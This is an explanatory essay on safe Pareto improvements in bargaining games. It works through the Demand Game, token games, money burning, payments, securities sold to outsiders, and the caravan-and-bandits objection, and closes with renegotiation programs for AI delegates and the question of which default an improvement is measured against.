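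Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few conditions. The person must be able to rank any two gambles, and the rankings must not be circular. Mixing the same third prospect into two gambles must not reverse their order. And no outcome may be so bad that the person would refuse even the tiniest chance of it. Someone who meets these conditions always prefers the gamble with the higher expected payoff. The numbers are then fixed except for the two free choices at the start, so we can multiply all of a party's payoffs by a positive number and add a constant without changing what they mean, just as we can convert a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

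Suppose Bobbesia's parliament had started with 27 for winning and −23 for war. The same two gambles would then give 17 for both refraining and 7 for yielding. Each new number is ten times the old one plus 7:

| | Bobbesia demands, armed | Bobbesia refrains, armed |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands, armed** | −3, −23 | 2, 7 |
| **Aliceland refrains, armed** | 0, 27 | 1, 17 |

The SPI works as before. The commissions still score an unarmed clash as if it were war, which is now −23 for Bobbesia's commission. The true payoffs of the clash are 1 and 17, so each country still prefers it to war. The commissions also have no reason to bargain differently. In the symmetric equilibrium of the first table, each side demands with probability 1/4, and rescaling doesn't change this.

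A method that added up payoffs would rank the outcomes differently after this change. In the original table, the payoffs total 2 whichever party gets the desert. In the new one, they total 27 if Bobbesia gets it and 9 if Aliceland does. So the Demand Game's SPI does avoid interpersonal comparisons, meaning judgements that one party's gain is larger or smaller than another's.

A safe Pareto improvement does require that each player's own payoffs be comparable across the games in question, at least in their order, as Oesterheld and Conitzer say in their 2025 paper. In their Chicken example, the third game has higher payoffs than the second. Merely rewriting the second game in new units could raise the numbers just as much without anybody gaining anything. The third game is an improvement only if both tables use the same scale for each player. This requirement is modest, since a parliament that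 can't say whether it prefers an unarmed clash to a war can't judge any proposal to replace one with the other.

The conditions on gambles exclude some principals. A parliament that would not accept even a one-in-a-billion chance of war for any prize cannot assign war a finite payoff, so no table of this kind can represent its preferences. Such absolute prohibitions are common in ethics and generally hard to model in game theory. The parliament could still recognize that an unarmed clash is better than a war, but it would no longer have the theory's reason to expect the commissions to bargain as before.

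### Why the intervals matter

We can check that an SPI improves every outcome using only each party's ranking of the outcomes. But we need more information to predict that the delegates will play the new game like the old one, because two payoff tables with the same rankings may not be isomorphic.

If the parliaments told their commissions to score the unarmed clash at −1 instead of −3, each commission would still rank winning first, then both refraining, then yielding, then the clash. But multiplying every score by one number and adding another cannot turn −3 into −1 while leaving 0, 1 and 2 unchanged. With the clash at −3, a commission prefers risking the clash to mutual restraint only if its chance of winning is above 80 per cent. With the clash at −1, that threshold falls to two-thirds. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side now demands half the time instead of a quarter.

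This breaks the guarantee, because Bobbesia's commission might now demand where both commissions would have refrained, leaving Aliceland with 0 instead of 1. An SPI must therefore also preserve attitudes to risk, and the commissions must be exactly as averse to the harmless clash as they would have been to war.

In the Demand Game, nobody has to measure that dread, because the parliaments can tell their commissions to treat the clash as being as bad as war, however bad that is. Other kinds of SPI require the actual numbers.

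### Token games with real payoffs

A commission that scores a peaceful quarrel as a war uses fictitious payoffs. The other side has to believe that it does so, which requires seeing clearly how the commission makes decisions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* points out that this may be impossible when the decisions happen in the minds of people with their own stake in the outcome. Its alternative, the token game, lets the parties play for themselves and for real payoffs.

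The paper's example is a dispute over a seaway that melting ice has opened between two countries. Each can claim either the disputed part or the full seaway, including the other's waters, and can back its claim with its navy or with a diplomatic announcement. Claiming the full seaway is dominated, because a country that does so alone provokes international outrage. So by default both countries claim only the disputed part, and each chooses only how to back its claim.

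Instead, each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a slip of paper, and they reveal the slips together. They have agreed in advance on a lottery over real actions for each combination of answers. A public coin toss or its cryptographic equivalent settles the lottery, and everyone can see afterwards whether both countries kept the agreement.

| Moves | Default payoffs | Token payoffs | Lottery that produces them |
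|---|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 40% chance for each country of taking the full seaway (8 for it, −1 for the other), 20% chance of joint control (2, 2) |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | 2/3 chance that the first takes the full seaway, 1/3 chance that the second does |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | Even odds of war and joint control |

Every payoff *v* has become 0.6*v* + 2, so the token game is isomorphic to the default and nobody does worse. (The paper prints −5.5 for the last pair, but its own formula gives −4.)

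The last row shows the drawback of using real payoffs. When both slips read "navy", the countries still go to war half the time, although they could have agreed on joint control. Suppose they had replaced war with joint control and left the other default payoffs alone. Against an announcement, sending the navy would then give 5 and announcing would give 2. Against a navy, sending the navy would give 2 and announcing would give 0. Both countries would always send the navy, just as both commissions in the Demand Game would always demand after plain disarmament. Without a false score, the contest stays the same only if the real losses stay in proportion.

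In the Demand Game, this requirement rules out any improvement by a token game. The outcomes (2, 0) and (0, 2) are already Pareto-optimal, so both must stay as they are. Each country's new payoffs must be a positive multiple of its old ones plus a constant. If 0 stays at 0 and 2 stays at 2, the multiple must be 1 and the constant 0, so every other payoff stays the same too, including the −3 for war. The standard example of an SPI therefore has no counterpart among token games with real payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer's earlier version of token games avoids this problem because it also lets the principals give their delegates any scores they like. The commissions could then play as if war were still a possible outcome, and the countries could replace war alone with something better.

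*Promises Made, Promises Kept* also covers a case in which proportions don't matter. Sometimes a player can prove what it would have done, for instance because it had already planned to copy a public figure's strategy or follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. If all players can do this, they can commit to replacing each default outcome with a better one, so nobody has to predict how they would play a new game. If each replacement is a definite outcome and not a lottery, the parties' rankings of the outcomes are enough to check that it is better.

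### Burning payoffs

The later paper by Sauerberg and Oesterheld adds three tools to token games. The first is a commitment to destroy some of one's own payoff, for example by burning money. This can help keep payoffs in proportion, though it seems an odd way to make anyone better off.

Their example is a version of rock-paper-scissors with the moves Hawk, Dove and Crazy. When Player 1 plays Hawk and Player 2 plays Dove, the payoffs are 6 and 2. This outcome is Pareto-optimal, so its payoffs must stay the same. Player 2 has other payoffs both above and below 2. Any affine transformation that keeps 2 fixed but changes the others would lower those on one side of 2, so none of Player 2's payoffs can change. Player 1's highest payoff is 6, so Player 1's other payoffs can rise, and the SPI moves each one halfway to 6.

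One of the outcomes to improve is (4, 0), which should become (5, 0). The players have no way to raise Player 1's payoff without also raising Player 2's. They have an outcome worth 5 to each, but ordinary play never reaches it because it involves dominated moves. So they commit to play that outcome, and Player 2 burns all 5 units of payoff.

Player 2 ends up with 0, as before, and Player 1 gains 1. Letting Player 2 keep the 5 units would change Player 2's incentives, and so might change how both play, even though it looks like a better deal for everyone. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in two-player games where plain token games offer no SPI, burning can help at most one of the players.

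Burning still requires no common scale. Each player destroys some of its own payoff, and rescaling that player's numbers rescales the amount burned.

### Payments between the players

The second tool is payment from one player to another. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players can transfer payoffs "losslessly, linearly, and without any budget constraints". Under these assumptions, the players can reach any pair of payoffs whose total lies between the lowest and highest totals in the original game. Computing these totals requires measuring both players' payoffs on a common scale.

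They illustrate payments with a lopsided game of Chicken. If only Player 1 dares, the payoffs are 6 and 1. If only Player 2 dares, they are 1 and 5. Both get 3 if both swerve and −9 if both dare. No action is dominated, so restricting and rescoring the existing moves, as in the Demand Game, can't improve this game. Neither can a token game with real payoffs, even with burning, but a token game with payments can. The highest total is 7, at (6, 1), so the payoffs there can't change. Player 2's payoff of 1 lies between −9 and 5, so none of Player 2's payoffs can change. Player 1's payoff of 6 is the maximum, so Player 1's other payoffs can rise towards it. The best the players can do is turn each of Player 1's payoffs *v* into 0.8*v* + 1.2.

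For example, when the tokens indicate that only Player 2 dares, Player 1 dares in reality and Player 2 swerves. Player 1 then transfers 4 of the 6 to Player 2, which changes the payoffs from (6, 1) to (2, 5). Player 2 gets the same 5 as by default, and Player 1 gets 2 instead of 1.

Doubling all of Player 2's payoffs would make no difference in the Demand Game. Here it changes who can gain, provided that a payment still takes one unit from one player and gives one unit to the other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld do not work out this variant, so the last two columns below are a new calculation based on their theorem about when payments allow an SPI.

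| Who dares | Default | With payments | Default, Player 2's payoffs doubled | With payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −9, −9 | −6, −9 | −9, −18 | −9, −7.5 |
| Only Player 1 | 6, 1 | 6, 1 | 6, 2 | 6, 5 |
| Only Player 2 | 1, 5 | 2, 5 | 1, 10 | 1, 10 |
| Neither | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 | 3, 6 | 3, 7.5 |

The highest total is now 11, at (1, 10). Player 1's payoff there, 1, lies between −9 and 6, so Player 1's payoffs can't change. Player 2's payoff there, 10, is Player 2's maximum, so Player 2's other payoffs can rise towards it. When only Player 1 dares, Player 1 must still get 6, which leaves at most 11 − 6 = 5 for Player 2. Replacing each of Player 2's payoffs *v* with 0.625*v* + 3.75 keeps 10 at 10 and raises 2 to 5. The other two outcomes stay within the limit of 11, so this is the best available SPI. Player 1 gains nothing in any of the four outcomes.

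### Facts about money or judgements about people

Doubling Player 2's payoffs made a difference because the rate of exchange stayed at one to one. Each unit Player 1 gives up still gives Player 2 one unit, but that now equals only half of one of Player 2's original units. If the rate had doubled too, we would only have relabelled the game, and Player 1 would gain as before.

Let *r* be the amount, in the original units, that Player 2 gains when Player 1 gives up one unit. On Player 2's scale, (6, 1) is worth 6*r* + 1 in total and (1, 5) is worth *r* + 5, so the totals are equal when *r* = 0.8. Only Player 1 can gain from payments if *r* is higher than that, only Player 2 can if it is lower, and neither can if it is exactly 0.8.

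If the players pay each other in money, we can work out *r* from facts about each player separately. We ask each player how many dollars winning is worth to them, then write both sets of payoffs in dollars. We don't have to decide whether a dollar does more good for one player than for the other. Using dollars as a common scale is therefore consistent with the claim that SPIs avoid interpersonal comparisons of welfare.

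But measuring payoffs in dollars favours people with money. Suppose Player 2 becomes so rich that a dollar matters only half as much to it as before. It would now pay twice as many dollars for the same result, so its payoffs in dollars double, as in the last two columns of the table. Player 1 then loses the chance to gain from an SPI and Player 2 acquires one, though neither player's feelings about daring or swerving have changed. Neither player ever does worse than by default, but anyone who thinks wealth shouldn't decide who gains from an SPI has reason to object.

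When the parties have nothing to pay each other with, an analyst might still put their payoffs on a common scale by judging how much each of them cares. This would be an interpersonal comparison in the full sense, but it wouldn't help construct an SPI with payments, because the parties would still have nothing to transfer.

The three assumptions about payments also matter in practice. If one-fifth of every payment were lost in the original lopsided game, Player 1 would have to pay 5 units to give Player 2 the necessary 4, which would remove Player 1's gain. Linearity means that a dollar is worth the same to a player after a disaster as after a win. Ignoring budgets means assuming that a player can always pay, which is doubtful when money is most unequal.

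### Selling a security to an outsider

Payments don't help when every outcome except the disaster already has the highest possible total payoff, as in ordinary Chicken and the Demand Game. For such games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outsider.

The players create a security, a financial contract that pays its holder when their token game ends badly. They sell it before they play and split the proceeds. If the result of the token game corresponds to the disaster, the players carry out a harmless outcome instead and pay the holder enough to leave each of them as badly off as the disaster would have, apart from the proceeds of the sale. The players still have as much to lose, but their loss becomes income for the holder instead of being wasted.

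The same arithmetic applies to the Demand Game if the countries' payoffs are in money. Peace has a total payoff of 2 and war has −6, so the security pays 8 when the tokens point to war, with each country paying 4. In the symmetric equilibrium this happens one time in sixteen, so the security is worth 0.5 to a buyer who expects that equilibrium. Each country receives 0.25, which raises its expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. The original SPI with the false scores achieves the same average in that equilibrium.

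This works so widely because the sale adds the same amount to a player's payoff in every outcome, which leaves the ratios between payoff differences unchanged. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an SPI exists in almost every game that isn't constant-sum if some buyer thinks every undominated outcome is possible and will pay something for any security with a positive expected value. The buyer is making an ordinary bet and isn't guaranteed to profit.

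The sale requires that the players not commit themselves to reckless strategies beforehand to drive up the price, and that the buyer be unable to influence the game. The players also mustn't learn from the price how likely others think a disaster is, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest keeping the proceeds in escrow until the game is over. If nobody is willing to put a probability on the disaster, two groups of players with separate disputes can swap securities. Each group then receives whatever the other group would have wasted.

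### How often the methods work

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested most of these methods on random two-player games. They generated 50,000 games for each size from three to nine actions per player, drawing each payoff independently from the range 0 to 1. For each game, they computed whether an SPI existed and how much the best one increased the sum of the players' payoffs. They treated all outcomes left after removing dominated actions as equally likely.

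| Method | SPI exists | SPI can help only one player | SPI can help both | Mean gain in summed payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious payoffs | 6.4% | 0% | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| Fictitious payoffs with payments | 12.1% | 0% | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 2.6% | 8.0% | 0.049 |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 13.3% | 0.151 |

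Most of the advantage of token games with payments comes from games in which only one player can gain. If we count only games in which both can gain, they work in 13.3 per cent, barely more often than fictitious payoffs with payments. Agreeing on a single fixed outcome, without any token game, is already an SPI in 7.5 per cent of the games. The proportions also depend on which actions the delegates can be relied on to avoid. If the delegates also avoid any action that some random mixture of other actions would always beat, SPIs with payments exist in 51.6 per cent of games.

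Scoring the methods by summed payoffs is a value choice. An SPI that gives one player 0.3 and the other nothing scores higher than one that gives each of them 0.1. The score also requires probabilities and a common scale, both of which the original SPIs were designed not to need. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call the assumption of equal likelihood a rough proxy, and their algorithms can just as well maximise the smaller of the two players' gains or a weighted sum. So the summed score is part of the test and doesn't affect the guarantee.

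Drawing both players' payoffs from the same range puts them on a common scale. Doubling all of Player 2's payoffs would not change which games have SPIs with fictitious payoffs, plain tokens or burning, as long as no payments were involved. It would change the mean gains for every method, and could change the number of games that payments can improve. Real disputes are unlikely to resemble random tables, so the percentages are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often an SPI will be available.

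### What a payoff table leaves out

Even perfectly measured payoffs may not determine how people play, because people may choose options that stand out, which Schelling called focal points. When he asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they couldn't arrange a place beforehand, a majority chose Grand Central Station, even though every meeting place would have the same payoff in a payoff table.

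This can hurt one side more than the other. Suppose Bobbesian herders have used the desert for generations, and by default both commissions would let this history decide the dispute, so Bobbesia would get the desert. If the countries then replace the armed contest with one that has the same payoffs but moves called X and Y, nothing about the new moves would remind the commissions of the herders, and both might demand the desert. Bobbesia would lose the advantage its history gave it, and the new contest would not be an SPI. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention translating the context along with the moves as one remedy. Keeping the old names is a start, although a commission may still feel that history matters less in a game played with slips of paper.

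AI delegates don't automatically treat equal payoffs alike either. Oesterheld and colleagues tried four ways of getting agents based on language models to react to threats of burning money as they do to ordinary threats. Prompting alone worked less well than fine-tuning or adding steps around the model.

The table also doesn't represent rights. Its numbers could be the same whether the desert was unclaimed or Bobbesia owned it and Aliceland was trying to take it. If the two countries care about ownership, their payoffs can reflect that. If they don't, ownership doesn't affect which changes count as SPIs, even if an outsider cares about it.

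The value of an outcome sometimes depends on how the parties reach it. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that the reward in Chicken is the admiration of one's peers for accepting a grave risk. If two drivers settle the matter with tokens, there may be nothing left to win, because peers don't admire someone for writing "dare" on a slip of paper. The later examples that apply token games to Chicken have to assume that the winner still gets the reward. Similarly, a country that fights partly to show other rivals that it will fight may lose that benefit if it settles the dispute another way.

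DiGiovanni mentions two possible historical precedents for SPIs. One is single combat, in which champions fight in place of armies. The other is "counting coup", the custom among Native American peoples of the Great Plains of winning honour by touching an enemy in battle and getting away. Both avoid most of the deaths that a full battle would cause. But both are still dangerous, and without the danger there might have been little honour to win.

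## The default against which the improvement is measured

Replacing a battle with single combat is an improvement only if there would otherwise have been a battle. If the enemy would have gone home, the champion's death achieves nothing. Similarly, an SPI guarantees each party at least as much as it would have got by default, but this guarantee means little until we know what the default is. Definitions often don't specify it. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a plain-language account of work on incentives, describes an SPI as a change in how agents play "relative to some default".

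In the Demand Game, Oesterheld and Conitzer leave open how the commissions would bargain, but they take as given that the parliaments' default instruction is to do whatever is best for the country.

### Instructions the parliaments could have given instead

Oesterheld later noticed that this leaves a gap in the case for SPIs, and DiGiovanni restates the problem in an appendix to the 2026 agenda. The theory shows that the SPI, Γˢ, leaves every principal at least as well off as the original game, however the delegates play. But the principals could also have told their delegates to play some third game, Γ*, and the theory doesn't show that **u**(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ **u**(Π(Γ*)), so it doesn't explain why they should choose the SPI over Γ*.

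The parliaments in the Demand Game have a tempting third option. Aliceland's parliament could order Alice's commission to raise an army and demand the desert no matter what, and make sure that Bob's commission knows about the order. Bob's commission would then do best to arm and yield, which gives Bobbesia 0 instead of −3. Bobbesia's parliament could give Bob's commission the same order.

| Instructions | Aliceland's payoff | Bobbesia's payoff |
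|---|---|---|
| Both commissions get the default instruction | −3, 0, 1 or 2 | −3, 0, 1 or 2 |
| Both commissions follow the SPI | 0, 1 or 2 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Only Alice's commission must arm and demand | 2 | 0 |
| Both commissions must arm and demand | −3 | −3 |

If only Aliceland gives the order, it gets 2 for certain, the most it could get under the SPI. It only needs to know that Bob's commission avoids dominated actions, not how the commissions would have bargained. So the kind of reasoning that supports choosing the SPI over the default also supports choosing the order over the SPI, as long as Bobbesia doesn't give a matching order.

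Bobbesia has the same temptation, and if both sides give such orders, war is certain. DiGiovanni describes a similar danger for AI systems. Two of them might each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource before either can see what the other has done. They could try to avoid this by making each commitment lapse if it meets an incompatible one, but each might then worry that the other would exploit this by demanding more. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* adds that being able to read each other's decision procedures, which SPIs also depend on, could make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive.

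Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that conditional instructions can sustain any SPI. But such instructions could also sustain an arrangement in which Bobbesia always yields, since Bobbesia can't secure more than 0 against a neighbour determined to minimise its payoff.

An outsider who wants to help both countries can use Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2025 framework to compare any games on a menu. By the Pareto ordering, the SPI is better than the default, but neither the SPI nor the one-sided order is better than the other. If only Bobbesia would have demanded the desert, the SPI gives payoffs of 0 and 2, while the one-sided order gives 2 and 0. The outsider can therefore rule out the default but needs a further reason, such as a view about fairness, to prefer the SPI to the one-sided order.

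An SPI improves on the instruction a principal would have chosen anyway, but that default wasn't necessarily the best ordinary instruction available. A parliament that can't predict how the commissions will bargain may not know whether its default was the best one. Even if it was, an SPI can make a different instruction more attractive by removing the drawback that made that instruction a bad idea.

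### The caravan and the bandits

Vojtěch Kovařík, whose objection DiGiovanni cites, argues that SPIs work fully as intended only if everyone otherwise behaves as if SPIs did not exist. People who expect conflict to do little harm may bargain harder or choose delegates who do.

Kovařík's example is a merchant who sends a caravan along a road watched by bandits. The trip earns $10, and food costs each side $1, though the bandits can save that dollar by leaving the caravan alone and foraging. If armed bandits demand a share and the caravan gives in, the commotion ruins $2 worth of goods and the two sides split the other $8, so each ends up with a payoff of 3 after paying for food. If the caravan resists, the fight destroys the goods and injures both sides, leaving each with −2. By default, the bandits ambush the caravan and it gives in.

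Under the SPI, the bandits come unarmed, and the caravan responds as it would have responded to weapons. If it gives in, no goods are lost and each side gets 4. If it resists, it keeps everything and gets 9, while the bandits have paid for food and taken nothing, which leaves them with −1. The caravan's payoff comes first:

| | Bandits come armed | Bandits adopt the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| **Merchant orders the caravan to give in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
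| **Merchant orders the caravan to resist** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

In each row, both sides do better on the right, as an SPI requires. The bandits therefore want to adopt the SPI whatever the merchant has ordered. But a merchant who expects unarmed bandits will order resistance, which gives the merchant 9 instead of 4. The only equilibrium is the bottom right cell, and the bandits' payoff falls from 3 to −1.

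The table leaves out foraging, which would give the bandits 0. They would prefer foraging to robbing a caravan that is sure to resist, but their payoff would still be 3 lower than it was before anyone knew about SPIs.

Whether the bandits have gained or lost depends on the default we compare with. If this caravan, with these orders, had met armed bandits, both sides would have got −2, so the SPI helps them both. If nobody had known about SPIs, the merchant would have ordered the caravan to give in and both sides would have got 3. Compared with that outcome, the caravan gains 6 and the bandits lose 4.

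Suppose the bandits can take up farming, which is worth 1 to them. They then leave the road, the caravan keeps its 9, and most of us would call that a good result, even though the bandits are worse off. But Kovařík also considers rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters. The payoffs are the same, except that a caravan that sets out after the rangers have left gets −1. Once the merchant expects to lose little by resisting the rangers' demands, the rangers do better to give up and farm. The merchant then does better to stay at home. The rangers get 1 and the merchant gets 0, although both got 3 before the SPI became available.

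This could happen without any merchant planning it. Suppose there are many merchants and many groups of bandits, and successful strategies spread over time. The SPI spreads among the bandits because it does better against every kind of caravan. Resistance then spreads among the merchants because it does better against unarmed bandits. A principal who replaces delegates from time to time could likewise drift towards tougher ones without intending to.

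The bandits may be able to protect themselves by refusing to disarm. If the merchant can see whether they are armed before giving orders, armed bandits get 3 and unarmed ones get −1, so they should keep their weapons. If the two sides meet repeatedly, the bandits can do better by adopting the SPI and threatening to bring the weapons back if caravans start resisting, which can keep both sides at 4.

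Oesterheld replied that he was aware of the condition but thought it less unrealistic than Kovařík did. He agreed that it could fail over long periods. Someone who plans to hand their resources to an AI system in 20 years, and expects it to have a surrogate goal, might make many decisions differently in the meantime. But an agent that changes its own goals immediately will make all its later decisions with the new goals. And in an isolated dispute, the agent may not have much else to adjust.

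He also described two people who settle a dispute through lawyers. They sign a contract that pays each lawyer in proportion to the score in the new game and forbids any other payment. The lawyers may know that a bad score no longer means real damage, but it still lowers their fees. If a client begs a lawyer never to give in, the lawyer has reason to ignore the request. A caravan leader paid this way would be scored 3 for giving in and −2 for resisting, so would give in even if the merchant hoped the leader would resist.

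Oesterheld conceded that the weak point is the choice of lawyer. A client who hires someone for one dispute may pick a more aggressive lawyer because the SPI has made aggression safer. A client who sends their usual lawyer has less opportunity to do this. Kovařík suspected that people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realise. The contract therefore controls what delegates do once hired, but clients choosing a delegate still face the same incentive as the merchant giving orders.

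### Keeping demands the same

DiGiovanni's agenda provisionally defines three conditions that bear on this problem. Suppose the SPI **f** turns agent *i*'s original strategy pᵢ into a new strategy.

*Demand preservation* means that the new strategy makes the same demands as pᵢ. In symbols, d(**f**(**p**)ᵢ) = d(pᵢ), where d gives a strategy's demands.

*Participation independence* also requires that pᵢ be the strategy the agent would have chosen if its counterpart had not joined the SPI.

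*Foreknowledge independence* requires demand preservation too, and also requires pᵢ to be what the agent would have chosen if it had believed in advance that its counterpart would not join.

The last two conditions sound almost alike, but DiGiovanni gives an example that meets only the first. An agent demands 60 per cent of a pie whether or not its counterpart joins the SPI. Had it known beforehand that the counterpart would stay out, it would have demanded only 50 per cent. Its demand is participation-independent, since the counterpart's actual choice doesn't change it, but not foreknowledge-independent, because the agent asked for the extra 10 per cent only in the expectation that a clash would do little damage.

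The merchant is in the same position. The merchant gives the order to resist before the caravan meets the bandits, and neither the SPI nor whether the bandits turn out to be armed changes that order. So the merchant satisfies demand preservation and participation independence, and the bandits still end up with −1. But the merchant violates foreknowledge independence, because a merchant who had known that the bandits would come armed would have told the caravan to give in.

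The argument for participation independence is that joining leaves a counterpart in no worse a bargaining position than refusing would. That is true of the bandits, since −1 is better than −2, but they are still worse off if they compare −1 with 3.

DiGiovanni finds the exact argument for foreknowledge independence harder to state, though some researchers think the condition matters. One advantage is that it limits the damage when the other side turns out not to use SPIs. Suppose the merchant orders resistance because SPIs have become common, but the caravan meets armed bandits who don't use them. Both sides get −2 instead of 3. A foreknowledge-independent merchant would have avoided this by giving the order that was right for armed bandits.

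Even foreknowledge independence doesn't quite recreate a world without SPIs. If Aliceland learns that Bobbesia will refuse a harmless way of settling their dispute, it may conclude that Bobbesia wants a war, and change its demands. In a world where nobody had thought of SPIs, there would have been no refusal for Aliceland to learn from. DiGiovanni wants to test whether AI research assistants can spot arguments that confuse different notions of what an agent would have done without SPIs. These notions are easy to confuse, and whether the bandits gain or lose depends on which one is used.

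### When each party prefers to take part

DiGiovanni and colleagues ask when agents who do have probabilities and try to maximise their expected payoffs would join an SPI. In their model, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. The players choose their programs independently, and their beliefs about each other may be wrong.

In one of their examples, two AI assistants must agree on a time for their principals to meet. Meeting in the first slot is worth 3 to Player 1 and 1 to Player 2. The second slot reverses those payoffs, and the third is worth 1 to each player. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both players get 0.

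Suppose each side thinks the other's program will probably demand its own preferred slot unless it faces a program that never gives way. Each side then has reason to submit a program that never gives way, and the meeting doesn't happen.

A player can wrap any such program in a *renegotiation program*. If the other player hasn't also submitted a renegotiation program, the wrapper runs the original program. If they have, it computes the result the two original programs would produce against each other. When that result is wasteful and both wrappers propose the same Pareto improvement on it, they carry out the improvement; otherwise they keep the original result. Here, both could propose slot 3, which gives each player 1 instead of 0.

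DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to lose by adding a wrapper if the player is certain that nobody will punish renegotiation. A counterpart without a wrapper treats the wrapped program exactly like the original, so nothing changes. Nothing changes either if the counterpart has a wrapper but proposes a different improvement. If the proposals match, the player does at least as well as before. Adding a wrapper therefore never lowers the player's expected payoff, whatever probabilities the player assigns to the possible counterparts. To conclude that players will actually use wrappers, the paper also assumes that they do so when they expect the same payoff either way.

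The assumption about punishment is essential. Suppose Player 1's original program always picks slot 1, and Player 1 considers two possible counterparts. One gives in to programs without a wrapper but insists on slot 2 against any program with one. The other always picks slot 2 but will renegotiate to slot 3. Without a wrapper, Player 1 gets 3 against the punishing counterpart and 0 against the other. With a wrapper, Player 1 gets 0 and 1, respectively. If the punishing counterpart has probability *q*, Player 1 does better on average without the wrapper when 3*q* > 1 − *q*, that is, when *q* > 1/4.

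DiGiovanni and colleagues think such counterparts are implausible, since they would be responding differently to a wrapper that doesn't treat them differently. DiGiovanni adds in the agenda that an agent can offer to renegotiate only with those who don't bargain harder against SPI users. Anyone who bargained harder to exploit the offer would then lose it.

The agenda also gives a reason for doubt. Agents may be afraid to base their demands on fine details of each other's programs, since that could make them exploitable. They might rely on something cruder, such as whether the counterpart uses SPIs at all. An agent that doesn't use SPIs could then demand more from every agent that does, and a carefully worded condition in one SPI user's program wouldn't change its behaviour.

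The result also assumes that the players commit simultaneously, so neither can influence the other by moving first. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the central argument survives without this assumption, but says this needs a more careful check. The order of moves could matter, as in the example of the merchant who watches the bandits arrive. If merchants can respond to what they see, bandits who accept the SPI invite resistance. The first party to move might also reveal private information by agreeing to renegotiate.

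Players must also be able to verify what a program would have done against programs it never met. Otherwise, a player who offers to renegotiate can't rule out that the offer made the counterpart more demanding. People can seldom prove what they would have done in other circumstances. DiGiovanni wants to find out whether an AI system could avoid this requirement by adopting a surrogate goal and taking over all the bargaining. Its counterparts might then have to verify only the change of goal.

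Another theorem by DiGiovanni and colleagues, about programs that offer sets of acceptable outcomes, guarantees each player a certain minimum payoff. According to the agenda, the algorithm behind it needs reworking because it makes its fallback offer unconditionally, so a counterpart has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional looks like an easy fix, but DiGiovanni still wants to confirm formally that it works.

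Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem about wrappers only compares taking part with staying out, holding fixed the player's beliefs about the other side. The bandits' decision passes that test because they do better with the SPI against either order. But the theorem doesn't show that they do as well as they would have if SPIs had never been available.

### Adopting the SPI before other commitments

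One way to close the justification gap is to adopt a surrogate goal first and only then decide whether to make other commitments, as Oesterheld suggests. In the Demand Game, both parliaments would first tell their commissions to score an unarmed clash as war, then let them decide whether to bind themselves to a demand.

This removes much of the appeal of Aliceland's one-sided order. Alice's commission can still commit to demanding the desert, and if Bob's commission yields, Aliceland gets 2. If both commissions do so, their countries get 1 each from an unarmed clash instead of −3 from a war. Aliceland can therefore adopt the SPI first and still be stubborn. The SPI also leaves that choice to a commission that dreads the clash as much as war and has no reason to be more stubborn than before, whereas the parliament, if it chose the demand itself, would know that the clash was harmless.

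The order matters because the commission has to care about the clash when it sets its demands. DiGiovanni notes that if surrogate goals only work when they come first, AI developers could lose the chance to use them by making other commitments too early.

But by the time a parliament hands over the decision, it has already chosen the commission's members and perhaps made public promises about the desert. It may have done so knowing that an SPI was coming. Putting the SPI first prevents only the distortions that would come after it. This works best for an agent that can change its own goals as soon as it learns about SPIs, and less well for governments or companies that plan for years before delegating.

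The other approach is to look for an SPI that improves on any original strategy, so no single default needs defending. DiGiovanni presents the renegotiation programs as an attempt at this. A player can put a wrapper around any program, including one nobody has thought of yet. If someone objects that a third instruction would have been better than the default, the player can wrap that instruction too.

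This addresses the original gap well, at least for parties whose programs can read each other, but it also makes the choice of starting strategy more important. In the caravan example, the SPI improves on both of the merchant's orders, raising the payoffs from 3, 3 to 4, 4 and from −2, −2 to 9, −1. But the merchant gains so much more from the improvement to the order to resist that he switches to that order. So even if an SPI is guaranteed to improve on every possible starting strategy, the parties may not start from the same strategy as before.

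### Is the default a matter of fact?

What the commissions would have done is a factual question, even if nobody can answer it. The parties to an SPI can disagree about the answer, but they must agree on the question. They could ask "What would this caravan have done if the bandits had come armed?", to which the answer is resistance, or "What would the merchant have ordered if nobody had known about SPIs?", to which the answer is surrender. The merchant will prefer the first question because it makes the bandits' −1 look like an improvement for them. Both questions are factual, but no further investigation of the facts can settle which one should define the default.

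The date of the comparison can favour one party too. When players can prove what they had planned to do, as in one case in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, they won't dispute the plans themselves. But someone who sees an SPI coming has reason to prepare a tougher plan to reveal. The parties could insist on plans from an earlier date, but if Bobbesia has doubled its army since then, Aliceland will be happy with the old plans and Bobbesia will object that they understate its position.

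Threats raise the question of whether the default should include them at all. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models a threat as a bargaining problem in which the target pays the threatener an amount R to avoid it. Carrying out the threat would cost the target T and the threatener C. The paper places the disagreement point, meaning the outcome without a deal, at losses of αT and αC, where α runs from 0 to 1 and represents how credible the threat is. The Nash solution then maximises

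(αT − R) × (αC + R),

which gives R = α(T − C)/2 when T is larger than C. If the threat would cost the target 100 and the threatener 20, a fully credible threat leads to a payment of 40. At α = ½ the payment is 20, and at α = 0 it is nothing.

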